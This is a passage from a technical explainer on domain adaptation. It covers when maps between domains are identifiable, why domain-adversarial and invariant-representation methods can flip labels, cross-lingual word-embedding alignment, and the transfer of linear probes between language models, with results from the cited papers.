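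With one coordinate, this reversal is the only smooth alternative to the identity, but with two or more there are infinitely many. For example, one can rotate the points near the centre of a disc inside the square, while keeping the disc's edge fixed, without changing the density of points anywhere.

Popular methods for translating images have the same problem. CycleGAN learns a map together with its inverse and penalises any difference between an original image and the one it gets by applying the map and then the inverse. A spurious map built from an invertible symmetry also has an inverse, so its penalty is zero. Shrestha and Fu tested CycleGAN and several other methods on turning handwritten digits into the same digits rotated by 90 degrees, and the output was sometimes a different digit. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) reports the same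 fault in flow matching, a newer technique that moves inputs gradually along learned paths. Flow matching turned photographs of people into cartoons of other people.

Training can find the right map even when spurious ones exist. Gulrajani and Hashimoto report that mapping succeeded quite reliably on MNIST with several families of maps. But when many maps fit equally well, training finds the right one only because of the algorithm's inductive biases, and the developer cannot confirm from the unlabelled data that it is right.

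### Matching several groups at once

One remedy is to match the readings within groups of patients as well as overall. Suppose both hospitals record whether each patient is younger or older, and half of each hospital's patients are in each group. In both hospitals, 20% of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones are ill. Half of all patients are therefore ill, so 7 − x still matches the readings overall, but it fails for the younger patients because it would make 80% of their readings high instead of 20%.

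Curved maps do not work either. The only order-reversing symmetry of the younger group fixes that group's median, 0.32, while the one for the older group fixes 3.68, so no single order-reversing map works for both groups. That leaves x + 3 as the only smooth invertible map, and the developer has found it without using any diagnoses from the new hospital.

Shrestha and Fu (2024) call this diversified distribution matching. It uses an extra variable u that the true map should not change, such as an age group, and requires

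T#P_s(x|u) = P_t(x|u) for every value of u

The map is unique if the groups are diverse enough that any two separate regions of the input space, each open and connected, have different probabilities in at least one group. To see why, suppose some symmetry S, shared by all the groups, moves a point x. S then maps a small enough ball around x to a region that does not overlap it. Since S is a symmetry of every group, the ball and its image have the same probability in every group, which contradicts the diversity condition.

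More groups make diversity more likely. If each pair of groups fails the condition with probability at most ρ, the theorem gives a chance of success of at least 1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2) with I groups. With four groups and ρ = 1/2, that is 63/64. But the proof assumes that different pairs fail independently, which is doubtful when the pairs share groups.

The condition is also much harder to meet with many measurements than with one. A shared symmetry can shuffle inputs, but only among those with equal values of P(u|x). If a second reading follows N(0,1) in both age groups, independently of the first, then flipping its sign is a symmetry of both groups. If the diagnosis depends on that reading, the map can reverse the labels. For smooth densities, shared symmetries exist whenever the inputs have more dimensions than there are groups, because points can move along the surfaces where every P(u|x) is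 constant. A second theorem allows for violations and limits the map's error to 2rL, which is useful only if r, the size of the largest region that violates the condition, is small. L is the largest factor by which the true map stretches any distance.

The method nevertheless worked well in the experiments. Shrestha and Fu measured the perceptual distance between each translated image and the correct one, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.11 on the rotated digits, against 0.25 for the best alternative, and 0.29 against 0.38 for outline drawings of shoes translated into rotated photographs. A few groups cannot determine a map between images with hundreds of pixels, so part of this success must come from the networks' bias toward simple maps.

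The digit experiment used the digit labels as u in both domains, but someone who wants to transfer a classifier doesn't have those labels in the target domain. The shoe experiment is closer to a real case, since it used only the type of shoe. A third task, on faces, used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to annotate gender and hair colour automatically, so such variables are easy to obtain. Each added variable adds an assumption, because the class proportions then have to match within every group.

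### One paired example and a sparse map

Another remedy is to measure one patient on both sensors. If the readings are 1 and 4, the true map cannot be 7 − x, which would have given 6. This fails to distinguish the two maps only if the patient's first reading is exactly 2, because both maps send 2 to 5. Knowing one new patient's diagnosis would usually identify the map too, but a paired measurement requires no diagnosis.

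With many measurements, one pair is far too little on its own, because infinitely many curved maps pass through it. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) adds an assumption about which outputs depend on which inputs. The Jacobian of a map is the table of its partial derivatives, with one entry for each combination of output and input. If an entry is zero everywhere, that output does not depend on that input. Among the invertible maps that align the distributions and fit the pair, the method chooses one whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries on average.

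The theorem requires structural sparsity, which means that for every input, there is a set of outputs whose only shared input is that one. Suppose three outputs depend on inputs 1 and 2, inputs 2 and 3, and inputs 1 and 3, respectively. Each pair of outputs shares exactly one input, and each input is shared by one of the pairs, so the condition holds. The theorem also assumes that the Jacobian varies enough from place to place.

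An earlier theorem on separating mixed signals shows that the sparsest map can differ from the true one only by reordering the inputs, applying a separate invertible function to each one, or both.

**Alignment leaves a finite number of possible maps.** Each of those functions must carry the distribution of one input onto that of another. In one dimension, only two smooth invertible functions can do this: one keeps the order of the values and the other reverses it. With D inputs, there are D! ways to pair the inputs and 2^D ways to choose which functions reverse the order, so at most 2^D × D! maps remain. For three inputs, the limit is 48.

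A randomly chosen pair rules out every remaining wrong candidate with probability one. A reversal leaves only the median in place, and a wrong ordering agrees with the true one only on a set of inputs with probability zero.

The "probability one" claim assumes a perfect measurement. A patient whose first reading is 2.1 should have a second reading of 5.1 under x + 3 and 4.9 under 7 − x, so an error of just over 0.1 in the second reading could point to the wrong map. With hundreds of inputs, at least one of a patient's readings will nearly always be close to the median for that input, where a small error can have this effect. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover noisy pairs or finite samples.

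They tested the method on the rotated digits with a single pair, and measured the average difference between each translated image and the correct one:

| Training criterion | Translation error |
|---|---|
| Alignment only | 0.50 |
| Alignment and sparsity | 0.63 |
| Alignment and one pair | 0.65 |
| Alignment, sparsity and one pair | 0.20 |

Neither addition helped without the other, as the theory predicts. Diversified matching, with a digit label for every image, had an error of 0.35. The choice of pair had some influence. In five shorter training runs, each with a different pair, the error averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.09.

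But this is close to an ideal case for the method. Rotating an image by 90 degrees moves each pixel to a new place, so every output depends on exactly one input, and no invertible map can have a sparser Jacobian. The shoe images were harder. With one pair, the perceptual distance was 0.40, no better than the best methods that used no pairs. It fell to 0.38 with five pairs and 0.32 with ten, still slightly worse than the 0.29 achieved by diversified matching. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the need for extra pairs to imperfect training and to a Jacobian that is only approximately sparse.

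A more practical test used lung cancer cells. Biologists can measure which genes a cell is using or which parts of its DNA are accessible, but each measurement destroys the cell, so paired data are rare. The method matched the two kinds of measurement more accurately than an existing neural network. As before, the single pair helped substantially only when combined with sparsity.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that a sparse map is plausible because many changes between domains are local. Warping, sharpening or removing noise from an image makes each new pixel depend on a small neighbourhood of old ones, and a gene measurement may depend on only a few underlying factors. Changes that depend on the whole input do not fit the sparsity assumption, so the researchers had to replace a standard component of their image network that adjusts every pixel using an average over the whole image.

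Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees satisfies the condition when the inputs are pixels, but rotating a cloud of points by 40 degrees does not. In the second case, each new coordinate depends on both old ones, so no set of outputs can isolate one input.

Other assumptions could replace sparsity in the first step of the proof. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) recovers hidden variables without requiring a sparse Jacobian, by assuming that the variables influence the measurements in sufficiently different ways. Another option is to require the columns of the Jacobian to be orthogonal. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) shows that, for maps that preserve angles, this requirement rules out one common family of spurious solutions. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) instead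 assumes that only a few hidden components change between the domains. Under its conditions, the data determine the target's joint distribution of inputs and labels without any paired examples. Each of these assumptions concerns the process that produced the data, so the developer has to justify it from knowledge of the sensor, the camera or the cells.

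## Learning features that look the same in both domains

Many neural network methods learn a function g that turns every input, from either domain, into a list of numbers called features, instead of estimating a map between the domains. They adjust g until the features have the same distribution in the source and the target. Such features form an invariant representation. A single classifier h then labels inputs from both domains by their features, so the complete classifier is h ∘ g. In spam filtering, a good g might ignore the name of the user's employer, which differs between users, and keep signs that a message asks for a password.

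### The bound behind the method

The usual justification is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Fix a class H of permitted classifiers. Leaving out sampling error, every h in H satisfies

ε_t(h) ≤ ε_s(h) + ½ d(P_s, P_t) + e*

The first term is the source error. The second is half of a divergence, which compares how often two permitted classifiers disagree in each domain:

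d(P_s, P_t) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_s(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_t(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) |

The third is the lowest combined error of any single permitted classifier, which also appeared in the bound for optimal transport:

e* = min over h in H of [ ε_s(h) + ε_t(h) ]

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves e*. If h mislabels a target input, then either h* mislabels it too or the two classifiers disagree about it, so ε_t(h) is at most ε_t(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at most ε_s(h) + ε_s(h*) of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

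In the example of the sensor that reads 3 units too high, H contains the rules "ill above t". The rule "ill above 2" has a source error of 2%. Two such rules disagree on the interval between their thresholds, so half the divergence is the largest difference between the two domains' shares of readings in any one interval. That difference is 44%. The best single threshold for both sensors is 3.5, and its source and target errors add up to 31%. The bound on the target error is therefore 2% + 44% + 31% = 77%, while the true target error is 42%.

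A developer can estimate the first two terms without target labels, but estimating e* requires them. The developer measures the source error on held-out source examples and estimates the divergence by training a domain classifier, as for importance weights. If the classifier's error rate is r on equal numbers of source and target inputs, then 2(1 − 2r) approximates the divergence. The estimate is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes.

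### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turn the first two terms into a training procedure. Their network has three parts: the feature function g, the label predictor h and a domain classifier that receives the features. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network computes features for some labelled source inputs and some unlabelled target inputs.
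2. The label predictor changes so as to make fewer mistakes on the source labels.
3. The domain classifier changes so as to tell the two domains apart more accurately.
4. The feature function changes so as to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier.

In other words, g minimises

(label loss on the source) − μ × (loss of the domain classifier)

where μ sets the importance of alignment. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes a simple way to do this. Networks learn from gradients, which pass backwards from the loss and indicate how to change each parameter. A gradient reversal layer sits between g and the domain classifier. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −μ on the way back, so standard training software can handle both aims at once. Other methods replace the domain classifier with a direct measure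 of distance, such as the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features.

This procedure never measures e*, although changing g can change it. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath prove in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) that fixing a particular g, instead of allowing every permitted one, can only lower the divergence and can only raise e*. Training can therefore reduce the source error and the divergence, which the developer sees, while e* grows.

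### Dropping either condition

The bound guarantees transfer when the divergence and e* are both small. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues prove that neither condition is enough alone, even under covariate shift. If only one of the two has to be small, then for any algorithm and any sample sizes there is a pair of domains on which the target error is at least 50%, with probability at least one half.

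The construction for the first theorem also shows how importance weighting can fail. Each permitted rule assigns 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with label 1 everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95. All target inputs lie above 0.95 and have the same label, either 1 or 0. In both cases e* is at most 10%. Ordinary training chooses the threshold 0.85, which labels every target input 0. Importance weighting counts only the source examples above 0.95, so it labels every target input 1. One method is therefore right on every target input and the other is wrong on every one, but we cannot tell which is right from the unlabelled data.

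Source inputs above 0.95 have label 1, but covariate shift does not determine the labels of target inputs there if source and target inputs fall on alternate points, as in the construction described earlier. The second theorem uses that construction across the whole interval.

### A perfect alignment with reversed labels

*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment itself causes the failure. Source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0], labelled 0 up to −½ and 1 above it. Target inputs are uniform on [1, 2], labelled 1 below 3/2 and 0 from there on. The rule "1 if x is between −½ and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either domain.

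Now let the feature function be

g(x) = x + 1 if x ≤ 0

g(x) = x − 1 if x > 0

Both sets of features are uniform on [0, 1], so no domain classifier can tell them apart. In the source, the label is 1 when the feature is above ½. In the target, it is 1 when the feature is below ½. Whatever label a classifier h assigns to a feature value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other (the single value ½ has probability zero), so

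ε_s(h ∘ g) + ε_t(h ∘ g) = 1

A classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong. The terms of the bound show where the problem went:

| | Source error | Half the divergence | e* | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aligned features | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before alignment, the largest possible divergence served as a warning to the developer. Alignment removed that warning but left the bound at 1, because e* rose from 0 to 1. The developer could have detected this rise only with target labels.

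If g instead sends target inputs to 2 − x rather than x − 1, the features are still uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, but label 1 now lies above ½ in both, so a threshold at ½ classifies both domains perfectly. The training objective has the same value for either g. Zhao and colleagues' g matches each source point x to the target point x + 2, which reverses the labels, while the alternative matches it to 1 − x, which preserves them.

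To make this kind of failure explicit, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that replaces e* with the difference between the labelling rules. Writing f_s(x) and f_t(x) for the probability of label 1 in each domain,

ε_t(h) ≤ ε_s(h) + d̃(P_s, P_t) + min{ E_s|f_s(x) − f_t(x)|, E_t|f_s(x) − f_t(x)| }

The divergence d̃ is similar to the one above, and developers can also estimate it from unlabelled inputs. An earlier version by Ben-David and colleagues used the total variation distance, which developers cannot estimate accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. The last term is 0 under covariate shift and 1 for the aligned features in the example. It has the advantage of not depending on the class H, but computing it still requires the target labels.

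### Unequal class proportions

In that example, each class is equally common in both domains. When the proportions differ, even the best invariant representation causes errors, for the same reason an aligning map does. The classifier assigns each label at the same rate in both domains, so if 50% of the source and 80% of the target is spam, its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 30%.

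Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, D, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Their proof goes from the source's class proportions to its predictions, then to the target's predictions, and finally to the target's class proportions. The first and last steps are each at most the square root of the error in that domain. The middle step is at most the distance between the features, because the predictions depend only on the features. Therefore

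D(labels) ≤ √ε_s + D(features) + √ε_t

and, if D(labels) is at least D(features),

ε_s + ε_t ≥ ½ [ D(labels) − D(features) ]²

For aligned features and class proportions of 50% and 80%, the bound is only 3.7%, far less than the 30% from counting. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound can be loose. In their own example, the class proportions match, so the bound is zero, but the errors add up to 1. The bound is mainly useful for showing that better alignment raises the guaranteed minimum error. It still applies when each domain has its own learned feature function. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and to a popular variant in which the domain classifier receives the label predictions as well as the features.

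Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in three digit datasets: MNIST (60,000 training images), USPS (7,291) and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers (73,257). The proportions of the ten digits differ across the datasets. They ran domain-adversarial training from USPS to MNIST and SVHN, and from SVHN to MNIST and USPS. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A developer without target labels would have seen only the rise in source accuracy. The decline fits the lower bound, but features that match the wrong digits across domains would also produce it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of class proportions.

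### What merging inputs does to the labels

Zhao and colleagues' feature map g sends the inputs −0.3 and 1.7 to the same value, 0.7, although their labels differ. Johansson and colleagues trace the hidden error to such merging. When inputs with different labels share a feature value, the average label at that value depends on how common each input is, which can differ between the domains. The covariate shift assumption can therefore hold for the inputs but fail for the features.

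Deleting links can make a bank's notice and a thief's copy identical. If existing users receive equal numbers of each, the merged message has a 50% probability of being spam for them. If nine out of ten of these messages are fake in the new user's inbox, the probability there is 90%. The existing users and the new user would label every original message the same way, so deleting the links has created a concept shift that was not in the data.

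An invertible g never maps two different inputs to the same features, so it leaves the labelling rule intact. But it cannot make domains overlap if their inputs do not, and creating overlap was the reason for learning features. Some methods compromise by requiring that a second network can approximately reconstruct each input from its features.

Knowing that a good invariant feature exists does not help a developer who cannot tell which feature it is. In Johansson and colleagues' version of the earlier two-coordinate case, the label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive, and the two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and equal signs in the target. Each coordinate is invariant and predicts the source labels perfectly, but a classifier that uses the first gets every target label wrong.

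As well as keeping all the relevant information, a developer needs to distinguish the causes of the label from its effects. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* gives conditions under which several source domains can be used to identify features that contain everything relevant to the label and nothing else. For pictures of horses, these could include the animal's head, which helps define a horse, and a saddle, which is there because of the horse. Without separating causes from effects, the developer does not know which part of the joint distribution to carry over to the target, so the paper separates the features by causal role before adapting.

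Johansson and colleagues also argue that matching distributions is stricter than necessary. Transfer under covariate shift requires only that the source cover the target, so their bound penalises only regions where source data is scarce and target data is more common. The bound also includes a term for the information that g loses, which is again unobservable.

One experiment tested whether strict matching can hurt, using MNIST as the source and MNIST with some digits removed as the target. Every kind of target image also occurs in the source, so training on the source alone should do well. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as more digits were removed. When the target was MNIST-M, in which the digits lie on top of random photographs, domain-adversarial training helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source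 alone.

They then froze the aligned features and retrained only the final classifier on target labels. The resulting network was almost as accurate as one trained entirely on target labels. The features had therefore kept the information about the digits, and the errors came from applying the source's labels to them. When the target has no 0s, 1s or 2s, for instance, full alignment forces images of other digits into the places where the source has those three.

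### Matching features within each class

Unequal class proportions cause no conflict if the features match within each class instead of overall. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition generalised label shift:

P_s(g(x)|y) = P_t(g(x)|y) for every class y

Ordinary label shift is the special case where g leaves the inputs unchanged. A feature that equals the correct label always satisfies the new condition, even when class proportions differ between domains and the feature therefore violates overall invariance.

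Under generalised label shift, each class's error rate for a classifier built on g is the same in both domains. Each domain's total error is a weighted average of these rates, so neither total can exceed the highest rate, which the developer can measure on source data. The gap between the two totals is at most the highest rate times the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions. If one of two classes makes up 50% of one domain and 80% of the other, that sum is 0.6, so a highest rate of 5% limits the gap to 3 percentage points.

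The developer cannot match the classes directly without target labels. The practical method instead weights each source example of class y by P_t(y)/P_s(y) and aligns the weighted source features with the target features. It estimates the weights from the classifier's predictions. Suppose a filter flags 90% of spam and 10% of other mail in the source, and flags 74% of the target mail. If p is the proportion of spam in the target, then

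0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.74

which gives p = 80%. With many classes, solving such equations exactly is unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for the non-negative weights that fit best. They added the weights to three existing methods, including domain-adversarial training. All three improved, most of all when the class proportions differed greatly.

The estimate is correct if the features already satisfy generalised label shift, which the training is meant to produce. Weighted alignment does not guarantee generalised label shift. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the correct weights are all 1 and the alignment is perfect, yet the classes are swapped. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted alignment is sufficient if each class occupies its own region of the feature space, and the same region in both domains. Checking whether the regions match across domains requires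 target labels.

### When alignment helps

Alignment can still work. In the transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, each digit is equally common in both domains and the background is irrelevant to the label, so discarding the background removes no information about the label. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results in which classifiers trained only on source data reached over 55% accuracy, while those also trained on unlabelled target images reached over 80%. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, describe settings in which a large unlabelled target sample provably reduces the number of source labels required.

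*Domain Adaptation and Entanglement* (Koç, Soen and colleagues, 2025) compares domain-adversarial training with training on source data alone across six transfers. The last column of the table is for a network trained with labels from both domains. All figures are target accuracies averaged over three runs of a small convolutional network, so they are weak evidence about how alignment compares with a large pretrained model.

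| Transfer | Source training | Domain-adversarial | Labels from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 83.8% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| USPS to MNIST | 71.4% | 77.9% | 98.0% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 47.5% | 79.1% | 96.8% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 64.9% | 10.3% | 99.1% |
| Portrait photographs | 86.3% | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| Small photographs to corrupted copies | 37.7% | 60.9% | 83.8% |

Alignment helped in five of the six cases. In the sixth, from SVHN to MNIST, it reduced target accuracy to about the level of chance for ten digits. Source accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 86.6%, so a developer would have had little warning. The last column shows that a single network of the same kind could label both domains well, which rules out the lack of such a network as the explanation. This transfer also had the largest estimated difference in class proportions.

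The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of task. In the transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, alignment raised the accuracy of the network in the table by 32 percentage points but lowered that of LeNet, another small convolutional network, from 48.4% to 19.9%.

Koç and colleagues explain the variation with a quantity they call entanglement. When the class proportions are equal, it is roughly the distance between a network's outputs for source and target inputs of the same class, averaged over the classes. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a classifier with no source errors outputs 1 for every source input of class 1 and 0 for every target input of that class. Entanglement is then as large as possible, even though the overall distribution of outputs is the same in both domains. Koç and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, the distance between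 the overall distributions of outputs, and an entanglement term. Alignment reduces the distance between the overall distributions but can increase entanglement.

They also show that entanglement stays small if the class proportions are similar and each class changes from source to target through a chain of small steps. In one set of experiments, they compared a method that aligns outputs by Wasserstein distance with a version that also used target labels to limit entanglement. The labels raised accuracy on MNIST-M from 70.7% to 95.3%, and on the transfer from SVHN to MNIST from 64.8% to 93.9%. On the corrupted photographs, both versions stayed at about 10%, the level of chance, even though training directly on labels from both domains reached 87.2%.

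## Moving classifiers between embedding spaces of languages and models

Domain-adversarial training passes both domains through one feature function, so their features lie in the same space. Sometimes, though, the source and target inputs start in different spaces. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to an input, such as a word or an email, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Two language models give the same email different embeddings, often of different lengths. The fifth number in one list has no particular connection with the fifth number in the other, so a spam filter trained on one model's embeddings is useless on the other's without a map between the two spaces.

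Researchers can measure how much geometry two embedding spaces share by comparing distances and directions in them. A close match shows that a map could align the inputs, but that map may not preserve the labels. It is also possible for a map to preserve the labels without aligning the inputs closely.

### Matching distances instead of positions

Ordinary optimal transport needs the cost of moving a source point to a target point, which has no meaning when the points lie in unrelated spaces. Gromov-Wasserstein matching uses only distances within each space. Let C_ik be the distance between source points i and k, and C′_jl the distance between target points j and l. The method looks for the coupling γ that solves

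minimise Σ_ijkl γ_ij γ_kl (C_ik − C′_jl)²

with the same row and column sums as before. Matching i with j and k with l costs nothing if i and k are as far apart as j and l.

Suppose three source words have pairwise distances 1, 2 and 3, and so do three target words. Each word has a different pair of distances to the other two, so only one matching preserves all the distances. If the distances are 1, 1 and 2 instead, swapping the two words that are 2 apart also preserves them, so distances alone cannot determine which matching is right.

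The same ambiguity arises for the sensor that reads 3 units too high when half the patients are ill. Both x + 3 and 7 − x preserve every distance, so Gromov-Wasserstein matching scores them equally, although 7 − x reverses every diagnosis. For the cloud of points turned by 90 degrees, Gromov-Wasserstein matching rules out the map that ordinary transport produced, because that map changes distances by stretching the cloud. But it cannot distinguish between the four remaining rotations and reflections, two of which reverse every label.

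The new objective is also harder to minimise because it multiplies pairs of entries of γ and so can have several local minima. The standard algorithm solves an ordinary transport problem at each step.

### Aligning languages by rotation

Researchers first tested these ideas at scale on word embeddings. A word-embedding algorithm is trained on a large body of text and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. It determines only the relations between words, so a rotated copy of the whole space would fit the text equally well. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word vectors are arranged similarly in different languages, and learned a linear map between the languages' spaces from 5,000 pairs of translated words.

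Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, removed the need for the translated pairs. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a matrix W so that a second network cannot tell mapped source vectors from target vectors, as in domain-adversarial training. Keep W close to a rotation or reflection.
2. Choose frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours after the mapping, and treat them as a provisional dictionary.
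3. Recompute W from this dictionary.
4. Translate each word as its nearest target word, with a correction for vectors that lie near too many others.

The third step has an exact solution. If the columns of X and Y are the vectors of matched words, the rotation or reflection W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖ is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

Translation is a demanding test of label preservation because each word is in effect its own class. From English to Spanish, the method's first choice was right for 81.7% of words, up from 75.7% after the first step alone. A rotation fitted to a 5,000-word dictionary reached 81.4%. For more distant languages, the method fell behind the dictionary-based rotation, with 44.0% against 51.7% for Russian and 32.5% against 42.7% for Chinese.

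Conneau and colleagues also tried matching only the means and second moments of the two languages, which did not work. Even with distinct eigenvalues, second moments leave the sign of each of the 300 directions undetermined. The adversarial step can use the full shape of the distributions.

### Distant languages and mismatched text

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the same method on other languages. They also ran a version that starts from words spelled identically in both languages and then uses only the refinement step.

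To measure how well two spaces match, they drew a graph for each, linking words to their nearest neighbours. If A records which words are linked and D is a diagonal matrix of how many links each word has, the graph's Laplacian is L = D − A. Their measure compares the largest eigenvalues λ_i and λ′_i of the two Laplacians:

Δ = Σ_i (λ_i − λ′_i)²

The sum includes just enough eigenvalues to cover 90% of the eigenvalue total in one of the graphs. A Δ of zero means the eigenvalues match, and larger values mean the graphs are less similar.

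| Language pair | No known pairs | Identical words as a start | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% | 7.33 |

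The correlation between Δ and accuracy without known word pairs was about 0.89 in strength, but it covered only eight language pairs. Søgaard and colleagues computed Δ by comparing groups of words with their translations, so a developer could not have computed it in advance without a dictionary.

The middle columns distinguish between the lack of a good map and the failure to find one. For English and Finnish, a few words spelled identically in both languages were enough to find a rotation that translates 28% of words correctly, but the unsupervised method almost never found it. About one run in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek did reach roughly the Turkish level, so unstable training was part of the problem. The spaces shared enough geometry for an imperfect map, but the method could not reliably recover it from unlabelled data.

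Besides language distance, differences in training text and embedding algorithm also caused failures. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish embeddings on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. Accuracy was good when both languages used the same kind of text and close to zero when they did not. Accuracy also fell from 81.9% when both languages used the same variant of the embedding program to 0.0% when Spanish used a different one. The second set of Spanish vectors did about as well as the first on tests within Spanish, so the failure came from a difference in geometry rather than from poor vectors.

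### Better alignment after 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, replaced the adversarial step with Gromov-Wasserstein matching on up to 20,000 words, then fitted a rotation to the result. The new method matched the earlier one's 81.7% accuracy for English to Spanish in 37 minutes instead of 957 on the same machine. On a harder collection, where the languages' embeddings came from less comparable text, it translated 6.8% of English words into Finnish correctly. Rescaling the distances in the two languages to the same range raised this to 18.3%, compared with 1.6% for the method of Conneau and colleagues. A method by Artetxe and colleagues that repeatedly improves its own dictionary reached 33.5%.

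Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, who had found the failures two years earlier, revised the explanation in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020). They found that most of the variation between languages came from too little text and too little training. When they cut the Spanish text to the size available for a small language, Spanish became as hard to align with English as Quechua. Controlling for corpus size, topic and word endings reduced the gap between Spanish and Basque from 0.291 to 0.129, on a score that is 1 when the right translation always ranks first.

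More text can improve the best available map without letting an algorithm find it unaided, so the 2020 results don't necessarily conflict with a test in the 2018 paper, where 1.7 billion words of Finnish still gave an accuracy of 0.0%. The Finnish test measured whether an algorithm could find a map unaided. The 2020 experiments gave the algorithm a starting dictionary of 1,000 or 5,000 words, so they measured how good a map exists.

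Making two spaces more alike does not always help either. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) reports that Δ falls sharply when embeddings have fewer dimensions. When Søgaard and colleagues cut theirs from 300 to 40, accuracy rose from 0.1% to 15.3% for Finnish but fell from 81.9% to 50.3% for Spanish. Smaller embeddings match more easily partly because they lose detail, including some that distinguishes one word from another. *IsoVec* (2022) instead rewards matching geometry while the embeddings are being trained, which improved translation even without known pairs. It also found a less consistent link between Δ and accuracy than the earlier work had suggested.

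### Why two models can share a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the internal activations of a larger model. A developer might train one to detect toxic text and then want to use it on a different language model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) begins with an ideal case in which two models give identical output scores for every input.

Let h(x) and h′(x) be the models' final-layer representations of x, both with d numbers. Each model multiplies its representation by a readout matrix to get its scores, so

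Λ′h′(x) = Λh(x) for every x

Suppose that the representations span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d. Then Λ′ has a left inverse, and multiplying by it gives

h′(x) = Gh(x)

for a single matrix G, which the same conditions force to be invertible. If the readouts also include constant terms, the representations can differ by a shift as well, so the map is affine: g(h) = Gh + b. When the scores agree only approximately, a linear map still fits approximately, with an error that grows if Λ′ is close to losing rank.

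A probe f on the first model therefore has an exact counterpart on the second:

f′ = f ∘ g⁻¹, so f′(h′(x)) = f(h(x))

If f is linear, so is f′. The two probes give every text the same score, so they make the same mistakes. Here the pairing preserves labels because h(x) and h′(x) represent the same text, and whether that text is toxic does not depend on which model encodes it.

A classifier can transfer between two spaces even when the distances between their points differ. For example, among three representations at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10 and divide the matching readout weights by 10, all the scores stay the same and every linear probe still has a counterpart, but the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) becomes the third point. Gromov-Wasserstein matching could easily fail on two such models even though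 a perfect label-preserving map exists.

### Matching only what the probes can see

Real models do not produce identical scores, and aligning thousands of dimensions takes a lot of data. Lee and Kondor show that a developer can align far fewer. The weights of k linear probes form the rows of a matrix W. If Wv = 0, adding v to a representation changes none of the probes' scores, so the developer can ignore that direction. Ignoring all such directions leaves the probe-visible quotient, which has at most k dimensions. If the probes on two models can express the same set of functions of the text, an invertible linear map links the two quotients, however much the rest of the representations differ.

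In practice, the developer runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and fits a regularised linear regression between their activations. Let e be the root-mean-square difference between a probe's original and transferred scores. For any margin m > 0,

P(the two probes disagree) ≤ P(|f| ≤ m) + e²/m²

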